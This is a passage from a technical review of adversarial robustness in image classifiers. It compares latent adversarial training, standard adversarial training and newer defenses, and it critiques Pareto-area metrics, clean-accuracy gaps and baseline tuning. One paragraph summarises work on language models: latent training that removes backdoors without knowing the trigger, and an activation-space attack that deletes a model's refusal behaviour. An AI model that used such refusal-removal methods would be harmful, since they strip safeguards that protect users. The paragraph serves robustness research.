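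An update in latent training also takes only slightly more computation here than in standard training, however many rounds the attack uses, because each round runs only through the pooling and the last linear layer.

### Gains in the area under the Pareto curve

Casper and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's change in clean accuracy against its change in robust accuracy, with separate plots for the unfamiliar attacks, the patch trojans and the natural-feature trojans. In all three plots, every checkpoint on the Pareto frontier came from latent adversarial training.

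They measured the advantage by the area under the Pareto curve. Latent adversarial training improved this area more than adversarial training did, by the following amounts.

| Test | Extra improvement in area |
|---|---|
| 18 unfamiliar attacks | 68% |
| Patch trojans | 68% |
| Natural-feature trojans | 1.5% |

These percentages are hard to interpret because very different results can give the same number. As an example with invented figures, suppose each method has just one checkpoint, and the area is the rectangle between that checkpoint and a reference point. The reference point has the same robust accuracy as the starting network and 10 points less clean accuracy.

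| Adversarial training: clean, robust | Latent adversarial training: clean, robust | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| −4, +1 | −4, +1.68 | 6 and 10.08 |
| −4, +10 | −4, +16.8 | 60 and 100.8 |
| −4, +1 | +0.08, +1 | 6 and 10.08 |

The latent method's area is 68% larger in every row. The method adds less than a point of robust accuracy in the first row and almost seven points in the second. In the third it adds no robustness but avoids the entire loss of clean accuracy. The percentage also depends on the reference point. With a reference only 5 points below the starting clean accuracy, the areas in the last row would be 1 and 5.08, making the latent method's area 408% larger.

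Testing more budgets or saving more checkpoints can also enlarge the area by luck alone, because the frontier includes only the best checkpoints. A user who picks one budget and trains once would probably get a model behind the frontier.

The gain on natural-feature trojans may be small because clean ImageNet already contains images with these features and the correct labels, so any fine-tuning on it trains the network against the planted rule. The patches do not occur in clean images, so removing patch trojans depends more on the perturbations. If so, latent training is most useful for trojans whose triggers are absent from the available data, which are also the ones developers are least likely to notice.

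### Adversarial training and unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to the 18 unfamiliar attacks at most checkpoints in most runs. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that it could make networks more robust to their attacks. Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, because adversarial training improved robustness in some of their own runs and checkpoints.

The earlier results were much more favourable. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the first version of the benchmark paper, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with different $\ell_\infty$ budgets. They scored each network on six other kinds of attack, including snow, fog and warping. A score of 100 on one kind of attack means that the network's accuracy, summed over six attack strengths, matches the best accuracy of networks trained against that attack.

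| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score, $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The smallest budget more than doubled the score on the other attacks and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. Increasing the budget from 4/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by another 13.1 points and the score on the other attacks by 10.5, even though the network resisted $\ell_\infty$ attacks better. The budgets above 4/255 are therefore worse on both measures for a user worried about unfamiliar attacks. Kang and colleagues suggest that these networks fit the training attack too closely.

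One network adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget had 82.3% clean accuracy and a mean score of 46.8, and did better on both measures than the $\ell_\infty$ network with a budget of 8/255. The size of latent training's apparent advantage could therefore depend on the norm used for the baseline.

The short fine-tuning is a more likely cause of Casper and colleagues' result than training against excessively large pixel changes. The size of the changes does not fully explain the result, because even at 32/255, Kang and colleagues' network scored more than twice as high as the one with standard training. A network that starts from standard training and makes a single pass through the data may lose clean accuracy before it gains much robustness, and when it misclassifies a clean image, it usually misclassifies the attacked version too. Latent attacks just before the last layer may be easier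 to adapt to in that time. If so, the experiment shows which method works better for brief fine-tuning, and adversarial training could do better against latent adversarial training if given a full run.

The starting accuracy also matters. Kaufmann and colleagues tested full ImageNet networks on eight of their attacks at medium strength and averaged the accuracies.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy, eight attacks |
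|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ adversarial training, budget 1 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ adversarial training, budget 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| DINOv2, a large vision transformer | 86.1% | 27.7% |

A standard ResNet-50 classified only 1.6% of the attacked images correctly. If Casper and colleagues' starting network was equally weak in their tests, adversarial training could have lowered its robust accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and "less robust" would describe a very small change. The drop could have been larger if the network was more accurate under their 18 attacks, which it may have been.

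A large gain on one attack can also raise an average over many. In Kaufmann and colleagues' results, the $\ell_2$ network with a budget of 5 averaged 3.9 points higher than the $\ell_\infty$ network over eight attacks. Under the JPEG attack, its accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 6.9% for the $\ell_\infty$ network. Over the other seven attacks, the two networks averaged almost the same, at 10.2% and 10.4%. A gain averaged over 18 attacks could likewise come mostly from a few of them.

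CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under the eight unfamiliar attacks without adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack was about the same as that of $\ell_2$ adversarial training with a budget of 1, and its clean accuracy was 9.5 points higher. DINOv2 did better than all the ResNet-50 networks on both measures, but it is a very different model in size and training data. Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training only with adversarial training and random noise, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would outperform methods like these or improve results when combined with them.

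*Position* (2024), a paper on robustness to attacks that developers have not anticipated, describes further alternatives. One is adversarial training that limits perturbations by how different the two images look to people, instead of by a pixel norm. Another adds a penalty during training that improves robustness to these attacks, but a stronger penalty also lowers clean accuracy.

### Missing tests and the choice of layer

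Casper and colleagues left FGSM and PGD out of the tests because adversarial training had used similar attacks. This kept the test attacks unfamiliar, but it excluded the attacks against which adversarial training should do best. A network could be on their frontier and still have a robust accuracy near zero against an ordinary pixel attack at 4/255. There is no particular reason to expect training with latent perturbations just before the pooling layer to prevent this, since a small change to the pixels can grow through the earlier layers until it exceeds the latent budget.

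Kaufmann and colleagues' results show that a network can keep some accuracy under unfamiliar attacks while losing all of it under PGD. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network without adversarial training, had 87.3% clean accuracy and 19.2% under the eight unfamiliar attacks, but 0.0% under PGD at 4/255. Anyone defending against both kinds of attack would therefore want to know both figures for a latently trained network.

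Latent adversarial training also takes more tuning than adversarial training. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept the first one after the convolutions, which had high clean and robust accuracy. In preliminary experiments, latent training at the wrong layer did worse than adversarial training. The right layer also differs between studies. Park and Lee's network lost all its robustness to PGD when they perturbed only its last two stages. The studies used different training methods and tested different kinds of attack, so a layer that suits one purpose may fail for the other.

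Choosing the layer by its results on the test attacks also makes those attacks less unfamiliar. Kaufmann and colleagues intended eight of their attacks for the main evaluation and the other eleven partly for tuning. Casper and colleagues tested on 18 attacks together, and if they used any of them to select the layer, the 68% gain somewhat overstates the benefit against unfamiliar attacks. A developer facing an attack nobody has thought of would have to choose the layer and the budget without any results for it.

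In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) trained language models against latent attacks aimed at particular behaviours, which removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that uses access to the activations to delete the pattern behind a model's refusals. After this attack, a latently trained Llama 2 model still refused 16.9% of requests in a mostly harmful test set, compared with 38.1% for one trained on perturbed word embeddings.

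## The clean-accuracy cost in 186 robust models (2026)

To tell how much clean accuracy a network lost by being trained for robustness, a reader needs the clean accuracy of a comparable network with standard training, which most papers leave out. In July 2026, Bunzel added this figure for 186 robust models from four RobustBench leaderboards. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of standard networks with the same or a similar architecture, depending on the dataset and the attack. The 17.5 is too high because Bunzel compared some CIFAR-100 models with an accuracy measured on CIFAR-10.

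### Choosing a standard model for comparison

VanillaBench subtracts a reference accuracy $r$ from the clean accuracy $a_m$ of each robust model $m$:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m, r) = a_m - r$$

A robust network with 92.44% clean accuracy and a reference of 96.00% has a gap of −3.56 points. The gap measures only the clean accuracy lost to robustness, so a network with standard training would have a gap of zero even though it has no robustness.

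Bunzel took four of the five references from Papers with Code, a website that ranks published results. These are the best standard model, the median one, the median of the ten best, and the best one published by the end of the robust model's year. The fifth is a standard network with the robust model's architecture or a similar one. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

| Reference | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ |
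|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −12.01 | −7.71 | −29.47 | −17.88 |
| Best by the same year | −11.92 | −7.70 | −29.40 | −17.76 |
| Median of the ten best | −11.79 | −7.50 | −27.19 | −16.73 |
| Median | −11.41 | −7.11 | −24.34 | −9.48 |
| Same or similar architecture | −7.59 | −3.50 | −17.47 | −8.52 |

The gap to the best model is useful for choosing between a robust classifier and the most accurate one available. But it combines the effect of adversarial training with the effects of newer architectures and more training data. Bunzel tried to remove the effect of data by excluding standard models that had used extra images, but the best accuracy stayed the same on every dataset. On ImageNet that best model is CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so the website's label for extra data is evidently unreliable.

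The median depends on which models the website lists. Its ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models that saw only a few labelled examples per class. The CIFAR lists have only 20 to 22 entries. Niels (2026) explains in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that the site had reopened only that May and was still adding results gradually.

### Gaps to networks of similar architecture

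The comparison by architecture comes closest to measuring the effect of adversarial training itself.

| Threat model | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 |

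On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the gaps for individual models range from −15.76 to −0.11 points. The smallest is for an ensemble of two networks. Among models with an exact architecture match, the smallest gap is −2.18 points, for a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy but only 1.35% robust accuracy.

Four of the 98 models have a robust accuracy below 2%. Without them, the mean robust accuracy would be 55.7% instead of 53.4%, and the mean clean accuracy would hardly change.

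### A CIFAR-10 reference for CIFAR-100 models

For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used the accuracy of a related one. The most important case is WRN-70-16, a 70-layer wide residual network that many of the most robust models use. Bunzel compared it with the smaller WRN-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%.

This figure comes from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), which measured it on CIFAR-10 and gave no CIFAR-100 result for WRN-40-8. But Bunzel reports a gap of −20.21 for a CIFAR-100 model with 75.13% clean accuracy, which implies the same reference of 95.34%. Zagoruyko and Komodakis's best wide residual network reached 81.7% on CIFAR-100.

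Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 models contain a WRN-70-16. If Bunzel used 95.34% for all nine, replacing it with 81.7% would change the mean gap from −17.47 to about −14.2. The ten CIFAR-100 models with exact matches have a mean gap of −13.96, which supports the smaller gap. CIFAR-100 still has the largest loss of the four leaderboards.

On CIFAR-10, the same substitution probably makes the gap look slightly too small. WRN-28-10, which is also smaller than WRN-70-16, has a published accuracy of 96.00%, or 95.83% with the image preprocessing that Zagoruyko and Komodakis used for WRN-40-8. Bunzel counts a WRN-70-16 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, with 95.74% clean accuracy, as one of two robust models that beat their matched reference, but its accuracy is slightly below both WRN-28-10 figures.

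### Training recipes and contradictory captions

Even when the architectures match exactly, the robust and standard networks come from different projects. Bunzel uses a standard clean accuracy of 96.00% for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while the standard WRN-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78%. Using the RobustBench figure would shrink every gap for this architecture by 1.2 points.

On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues list a standard ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 64.02%, a gap of 12.5 points. The gap would be 14.6 points with the CutMix-trained ResNet-50 from the previous section, which had 78.6%. Bunzel chose the older ImageNet training recipes over improved ones, so these gaps are somewhat low for a user who would train a standard network with current methods.

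Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, although at least eight of the robust models have a modified architecture or combine two networks. The mean gap for ImageNet is therefore less certain than it would be if every match were exact.

Several captions in the paper contradict its tables. One puts the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model at 64%, far below the mean of 87.49%. Another gives the range of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 27% to 64%, but the leaderboard runs from 0.00% to 75.28%. A third gives 93.58% as the median accuracy of the ten best standard ImageNet models, which is impossible if the best model has 91.0%. The tables are more trustworthy because their means for the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models and for several years agree with the leaderboard.

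### The ten most robust models

Averages over a whole leaderboard include many old models, so Bunzel also compared the ten with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in each threat model, using references without extra data.

| Threat model | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.65% | −5.85 | −5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 93.80% | −5.70 | −4.90 |
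| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 74.87% | −21.21 | −15.13 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 77.94% | −13.06 | −4.56 |

On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the ten most robust models have 6.2 points more clean accuracy than the average model. This does not show that robustness no longer reduces accuracy, because nine of the ten build on networks trained with 20 million to 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data.

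Two networks trained with the method from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* show how much such images can matter. A WRN-34-10 trained without them has 85.31% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy, while a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million of them has 92.16% and 67.73%. Their clean accuracies are 10.7 and 3.8 points below the 96.00% of a standard WRN-28-10.

The second comparison favors adversarial training, because the standard network was not trained on the synthetic images. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, extra images raised the accuracy of standard training by 1.2 points. If both networks had the same training data, the gap would probably be somewhat larger than 3.8 points.

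MeanSparse networks rank first in all four threat models under AutoAttack, but in none under the best known attack. On ImageNet, for example, the MeanSparse network's robust accuracy drops from 62.12% to 58.92%, which puts it third. The averages hardly change. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models, using the best known attack lowers mean robust accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Changes from 2018 to 2024

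Bunzel also averaged the clean accuracy of the robust models by year. Each gap below is the difference between that year's average and the highest standard accuracy that Papers with Code lists up to that year.

| Year | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, gap | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | −6.43 | – | – |
| 2019 | 86.99% | −12.38 | 62.56% | −24.98 |
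| 2020 | 84.56% | −14.94 | 60.25% | −29.95 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | −11.11 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | −12.00 | 72.64% | −18.36 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | −6.34 | 75.88% | −15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | −8.08 | 77.35% | −13.65 |

The 2018 CIFAR-10 gap of 6.4 points is misleadingly small. It compares that year's only robust model, Mądry and colleagues' contest network, with a reference accuracy of 93.57%, which is too low because Zagoruyko and Komodakis had already reached 96.2% in 2016. The gap was therefore at least 9 points.

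The jump in 2023 is based on four networks, all trained with at least 10 million synthetic images. The drop in 2024 comes from three networks trained without such images, which average 86.0%. The other seven from that year average 93.7%. Without extra images, progress has been slower and mostly in robustness. A 2022 network with the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues' has 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy, 1.6 and 13.8 points higher than theirs.

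The improvement on ImageNet is steadier, but part of it comes from better architectures. The four robust models from 2020 are all residual networks, while most of the recent ones use newer designs that also do better after standard training.

The leaderboard entries stop at 2024, so VanillaBench cannot show whether the gap has narrowed since then.

### How many images must be attacked

A gap of 7.59 points can be a good or a bad bargain, depending on how often attacks occur. Let $g$ be the size of the gap, $R$ the robust accuracy and $q$ the share of incoming images that an attacker has altered. Suppose the standard network gets every attacked image wrong. The robust network then loses $g$ points on the unmodified images and gains $R$ points on the attacked ones, so it has higher overall accuracy when $qR > (1-q)g$, or

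$$q > \frac{g}{g + R}$$

For the CIFAR-10 averages under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the standard and robust networks are equally accurate when the share of images attacked is 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44), or about 12%. If 100 of 1,000 images are attacked, the standard network gets about 856 right and the robust one about 841. If 200 are attacked, the standard network gets 761 right and the robust one 807.

The break-even share depends strongly on which standard model the user would otherwise choose.

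| Threat model | Against a similar architecture | Against the best standard model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 12% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 4% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 35% | 48% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 15% | 28% |

The corrected gap of 14.2 points lowers the first CIFAR-100 figure from 35% to about 31%. The ten models with exact matches give a similar result, 32%, because their robust accuracy on RobustBench is also slightly lower, at about 30%.

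These figures describe average models, but developers can choose better ones. The top CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It breaks even against a standard accuracy of 96.00% when 3% of images are attacked. Kumari and colleagues' latently fine-tuned network, which ranks 76th of the 98, breaks even at about 13% against the same architecture with standard training, slightly below the 15% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

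### Assumptions about attackers and errors

The formula assumes that the standard network gets no attacked image right. This is realistic for an attacker with full access to the network, since the standard WRN-28-10 and ResNet-50 above both have 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If a weaker attack leaves the standard network with accuracy $R_0$, the break-even share rises to $g/(g + R - R_0)$. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments with wide networks, accuracy under FGSM was 32.7% after standard training and 56.1% after PGD training, which also lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The break-even share is therefore 25% against FGSM alone, compared with 16% against 20-step PGD.

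The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within the budget. A sticker or a rotation may fool both networks, and then the user has lost clean accuracy for no benefit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions the use of AutoAttack at 8/255 as a general test for this field.

A third assumption is that all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an attacked image is $k$ times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes $g/(g + kR)$. With $k = 10$, it falls from 12% to 1.4% for the CIFAR-10 averages and from 35% to 5% for the published CIFAR-100 averages. A bank might accept many extra misread cheques to prevent one fraud, while someone sorting pet photos has little reason to accept any extra errors.

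The share of attacked images is also unlikely to stay fixed, because attackers can try again. If an attacker needs only one success and can submit different images, a robust accuracy of 53% offers little protection. The chance that five independent attempts all fail is $0.5344^5$, or about 4%.

Finally, the unmodified images in actual use may not resemble the test set. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network had 74.4% accuracy, and three adversarially trained ones had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable example for adversarial training, which helps on average across the kinds of image damage in that benchmark. But for a camera that often works in fog, the accuracy gap would be at least 35 points instead of about 8.

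## Newer defenses measured against adversarial training

Developers of new defenses usually report gains over an adversarially trained baseline. Since 2023, the largest gains in both clean and robust accuracy have come from training on generated images. Three methods that change the training procedure also raised the clean accuracy of wide networks on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 5 points, but much of their apparent gain in robustness came from comparison with weak baselines.

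### What a fair comparison holds equal

A new defense and its baseline should use the same architecture, training images, perturbation budget and test attack, and get similar amounts of training and tuning. A difference in any of these can affect the result as much as the new idea does. In the experiments described earlier, a higher weight decay alone added 3.5 points of robust accuracy to plain adversarial training, and early stopping added 8.

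Two methods trained for the same number of passes through the data can still get unequal amounts of training, because a method that attacks two copies of every image does about twice the work in each pass. Testing both with the same attack can also be unfair. If the new defense hides its gradients, the attack works properly only on the baseline, so the new defense needs to be tested with an attack adapted to it.

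One pair of accuracies per method is also not enough for a comparison. In the TRADES experiments, the same network reached 87.91% clean and 41.50% robust accuracy with a small weight, and 81.72% and 50.64% with a large one. Suppose a new method reaches 88% and 45% on that network. Compared with the large-weight result, it gives up 5.6 points of robustness for higher clean accuracy. Compared with the small-weight result, it gains 3.5 points of robustness at about the same clean accuracy. A reader needs results from several settings of both methods to tell whether the new one is better or only exchanges robustness for clean accuracy.

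Small differences can also be due to chance. Across three runs of plain adversarial training in *Robust Alignment*, the standard deviation was 0.23 points for clean accuracy and 0.37 points for robust accuracy.

### Generated images and larger training runs

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. After training on CIFAR-10, it can produce as many new pictures of cats or trucks as the user wants. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used a model that takes the class as an input, so every generated image comes with a label.

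Each training batch mixes original and generated images in a fixed ratio. One pass still covers 50,000 images, for example 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, so it takes as long as a pass without generated data. But the runs ranged from 400 to 2,400 passes, and those with larger datasets were usually longer.

The table compares networks with the WRN-70-16 architecture at a budget of 8/255. The runs with 1 million images used 400 passes, and the two larger CIFAR-10 runs used 2,000.

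| Dataset | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 million, older diffusion model | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 million, newer diffusion model | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 million, older diffusion model | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 million, newer diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million, older diffusion model | 63.99% | 33.65% |
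| CIFAR-100 | 1 million, newer diffusion model | 70.21% | 38.69% |

With equal numbers of images and training passes, using images from the newer diffusion model instead of the older one raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points and robust accuracy by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 6.2 and 5.0 points. People cannot see the difference between the two models' images. The older results come from earlier papers, so differences in other training settings may account for part of the gain.

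Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far more data and larger networks can go. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the resulting test losses under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

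Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same.

The fit suggested that the best network in *Better Diffusion Models* was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount to train a network with less than a third as many weights on more images. It reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the larger network. A larger training run produced the network that still leads the plain adversarially trained entries on RobustBench, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

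Even with perfect generated images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips.

The limit may come partly from the test. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Judging by their labels, 727 no longer clearly showed the original class, and some seemed to show a different one. Leaving these 727 out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The study is small, but it suggests that a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the true label, although the threat model assumes it does.

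Diffusion models can also help without generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training improved across datasets when the classifier also learned to match a diffusion model's internal representations.

### ARREST, AR-AT and Generalist

Other methods are designed to preserve what a network learns about clean images in standard training. One is ARREST, introduced by Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*. It starts with a network that has had standard training and fine-tunes it on attacked images for 20 passes. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty when the network's hidden activations for an attacked image point in a different direction from those that a frozen copy of the original network produces for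 the clean image.

ARREST also measures the angle by which the activations for the clean image have drifted. If it exceeds a threshold, such as 30 degrees, ARREST replaces the attack on that image with random noise. Raising the threshold favours robustness over clean accuracy, so Suzuki and colleagues could plot results for several thresholds.

Fine-tuning alone gave a wide CIFAR-10 network 87.54% clean and 48.74% robust accuracy. The penalty raised these to 88.52% and 50.20%, and adding the noise rule raised clean accuracy to 90.24% without changing robustness. The activations also stayed closer to the standard network's, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 after ordinary adversarial training, 0.75 after fine-tuning alone and 0.90 with full ARREST. Most of the gain in clean accuracy came from the noise rule, so starting from a standard network helps little unless something also keeps its activations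 close to the original ones.

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) presents AR-AT, which trains a single network on the clean and attacked versions of each image and pulls the attacked image's activations towards the clean image's. If an activation is 4 on the clean image and 1 on the attacked one, AR-AT treats the 4 as fixed and moves only the 1. An ordinary penalty would pull both towards the middle, which damages the clean value.

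AR-AT also gives clean and attacked images separate normalization layers, as AdvProp does, but at test time it runs every input through the layers for attacked images. On ResNet-18, the ordinary penalty gave 82.93% clean and 46.50% robust accuracy. Holding the clean activations fixed lowered both figures slightly when used alone, while separate normalization alone raised them to 84.35% and 47.96%. Using both changes raised them to 85.51% and 49.30%.

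The choice of normalization layers has a large effect on AR-AT's accuracy under attack. A ResNet-18 trained with AR-AT had 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD when it used the layers for attacked images. Switching to the layers for clean images, with all other weights unchanged, raised clean accuracy to 92.84% but lowered accuracy under PGD to 1.98%.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train two copies of a network, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. A third set of weights is a moving average of the two copies' weights, and from the 75th pass onward both copies periodically restart from this average. The final classifier is the averaged network, so it is no larger than the baseline. Training the standard copy adds only about a tenth to the computation needed for adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

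Generalist's weight averaging worked better than averaging the losses. On ResNet-18, a network trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss had 87.34% clean and 40.06% robust accuracy, compared with 89.09% and 46.07% for Generalist. Generalist's gains over adversarial training were smaller on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy from 34.96% to 35.88%, on a sample of 5,000 test images.

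### The same methods against a stronger baseline

These papers report different results for the baseline. The following results are all for plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Reported in | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Waseda and colleagues | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| Suzuki and colleagues | 84.71% | 44.19% |
| *Generalist++* | 84.32% | 44.37% |
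| *Robust Alignment* | 82.92% | 46.74% |

The robust accuracies differ by 4.3 points, which is more than the gain reported for many new methods. Averaging the baseline's weights over training is a simple addition that raises its robust accuracy further. *Robust Alignment* lists 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy for the baseline with weight averaging on PreActResNet-18, a close variant of the same network.

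For wide networks, the tuned baseline from Pang and colleagues provides an independent comparison. Their WRN-34-10, trained with plain adversarial training, reached 87.38% clean and 51.93% robust accuracy. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, and the last column gives each method's difference from this baseline in percentage points.

| Method | Its own baseline | New method | Difference from tuned baseline |
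|---|---|---|---|
| ARREST | 87.14%, 44.04% | 90.24%, 50.20% | +2.86, −1.73 |
| AR-AT | 86.06%, 46.26% | 90.89%, 50.77% | +3.51, −1.16 |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.06%, 46.26% | 90.06%, 54.03% | +2.68, +2.10 |
| Generalist | 87.32%, 46.11% | 91.03%, 52.91% | +3.65, +0.98 |
| Robust Alignment | 87.49%, 50.96% | 87.54%, 51.76% | +0.16, −0.17 |

ARREST's baseline has the same scores as Mądry and colleagues' 2017 contest network. ARREST seems to be 6.2 points more robust than that network, but it is 1.7 points less robust than the tuned one. On ResNet-18, with a different baseline, ARREST gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.0 points of robust accuracy.

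The gains in clean accuracy hold up better. ARREST, AR-AT and Generalist all stay about 3 points above the tuned baseline, and Generalist and the weight-averaged version of AR-AT are also more robust. But the tuned baseline did not use weight averaging, which gives those two methods an advantage in the comparison. Generalist and Robust Alignment also used slightly shallower networks (WRN-32-10 and WRN-28-10) than the baseline.

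Latent adversarial training can serve as a second baseline. Kumari and colleagues used it to fine-tune a WRN-34-10, which reached 87.80% clean and 49.12% robust accuracy. ARREST, AR-AT and Generalist improve on both figures, though the latent method started from a poorly tuned network. ARREST also works on the hidden layers, but it holds the activations in place instead of attacking them.

### Robust Alignment in detail

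*Robust Alignment* begins with an experiment on training images near the decision boundary, which the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the perturbations of these images barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of all the other images made the network much less robust.

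The resulting method, RAAT, uses smaller perturbations for images near the boundary. It also crops or flips each image in two ways, attacks both versions and blends the attacked versions into one image. A second term in the loss penalizes the network when its prediction for this image differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. If the network gives the unattacked versions a 0.8 and a 0.6 probability of being a cat, it should give an equal blend of the attacked versions a probability of 0.7.

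The theory behind this term is that hidden activations should change in proportion to the perturbation. For a perturbation $\delta$ and any fraction $\mu$ between 0 and 1,

$$h(x + \mu\delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big)$$

Under the equation, a quarter of the perturbation should move the activations a quarter as far as the full perturbation does. The paper presents this as encouraging the network's activations to reflect perturbations as long as its answer stays the same. But activations that the attack doesn't change at all also satisfy the equation, since both sides are then zero.

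The loss term also discourages the output from changing under attack. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, attacks on both versions can shift the blended score by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the same penalty as in ordinary adversarial training. The paper's theorem relates the term only to curvature because it assumes the attack budget shrinks to zero. Some of RAAT's benefit may therefore come from training adversarially on each image a second time.

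The table shows the CIFAR-10 results on ResNet-18 from the main experiments, which used the same code for every method and averaged three runs. Consistency training is an earlier method that trains the classifier to make matching predictions for two attacked versions of the same image.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
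| TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 53.20% | 47.72% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 54.55% | 47.94% |

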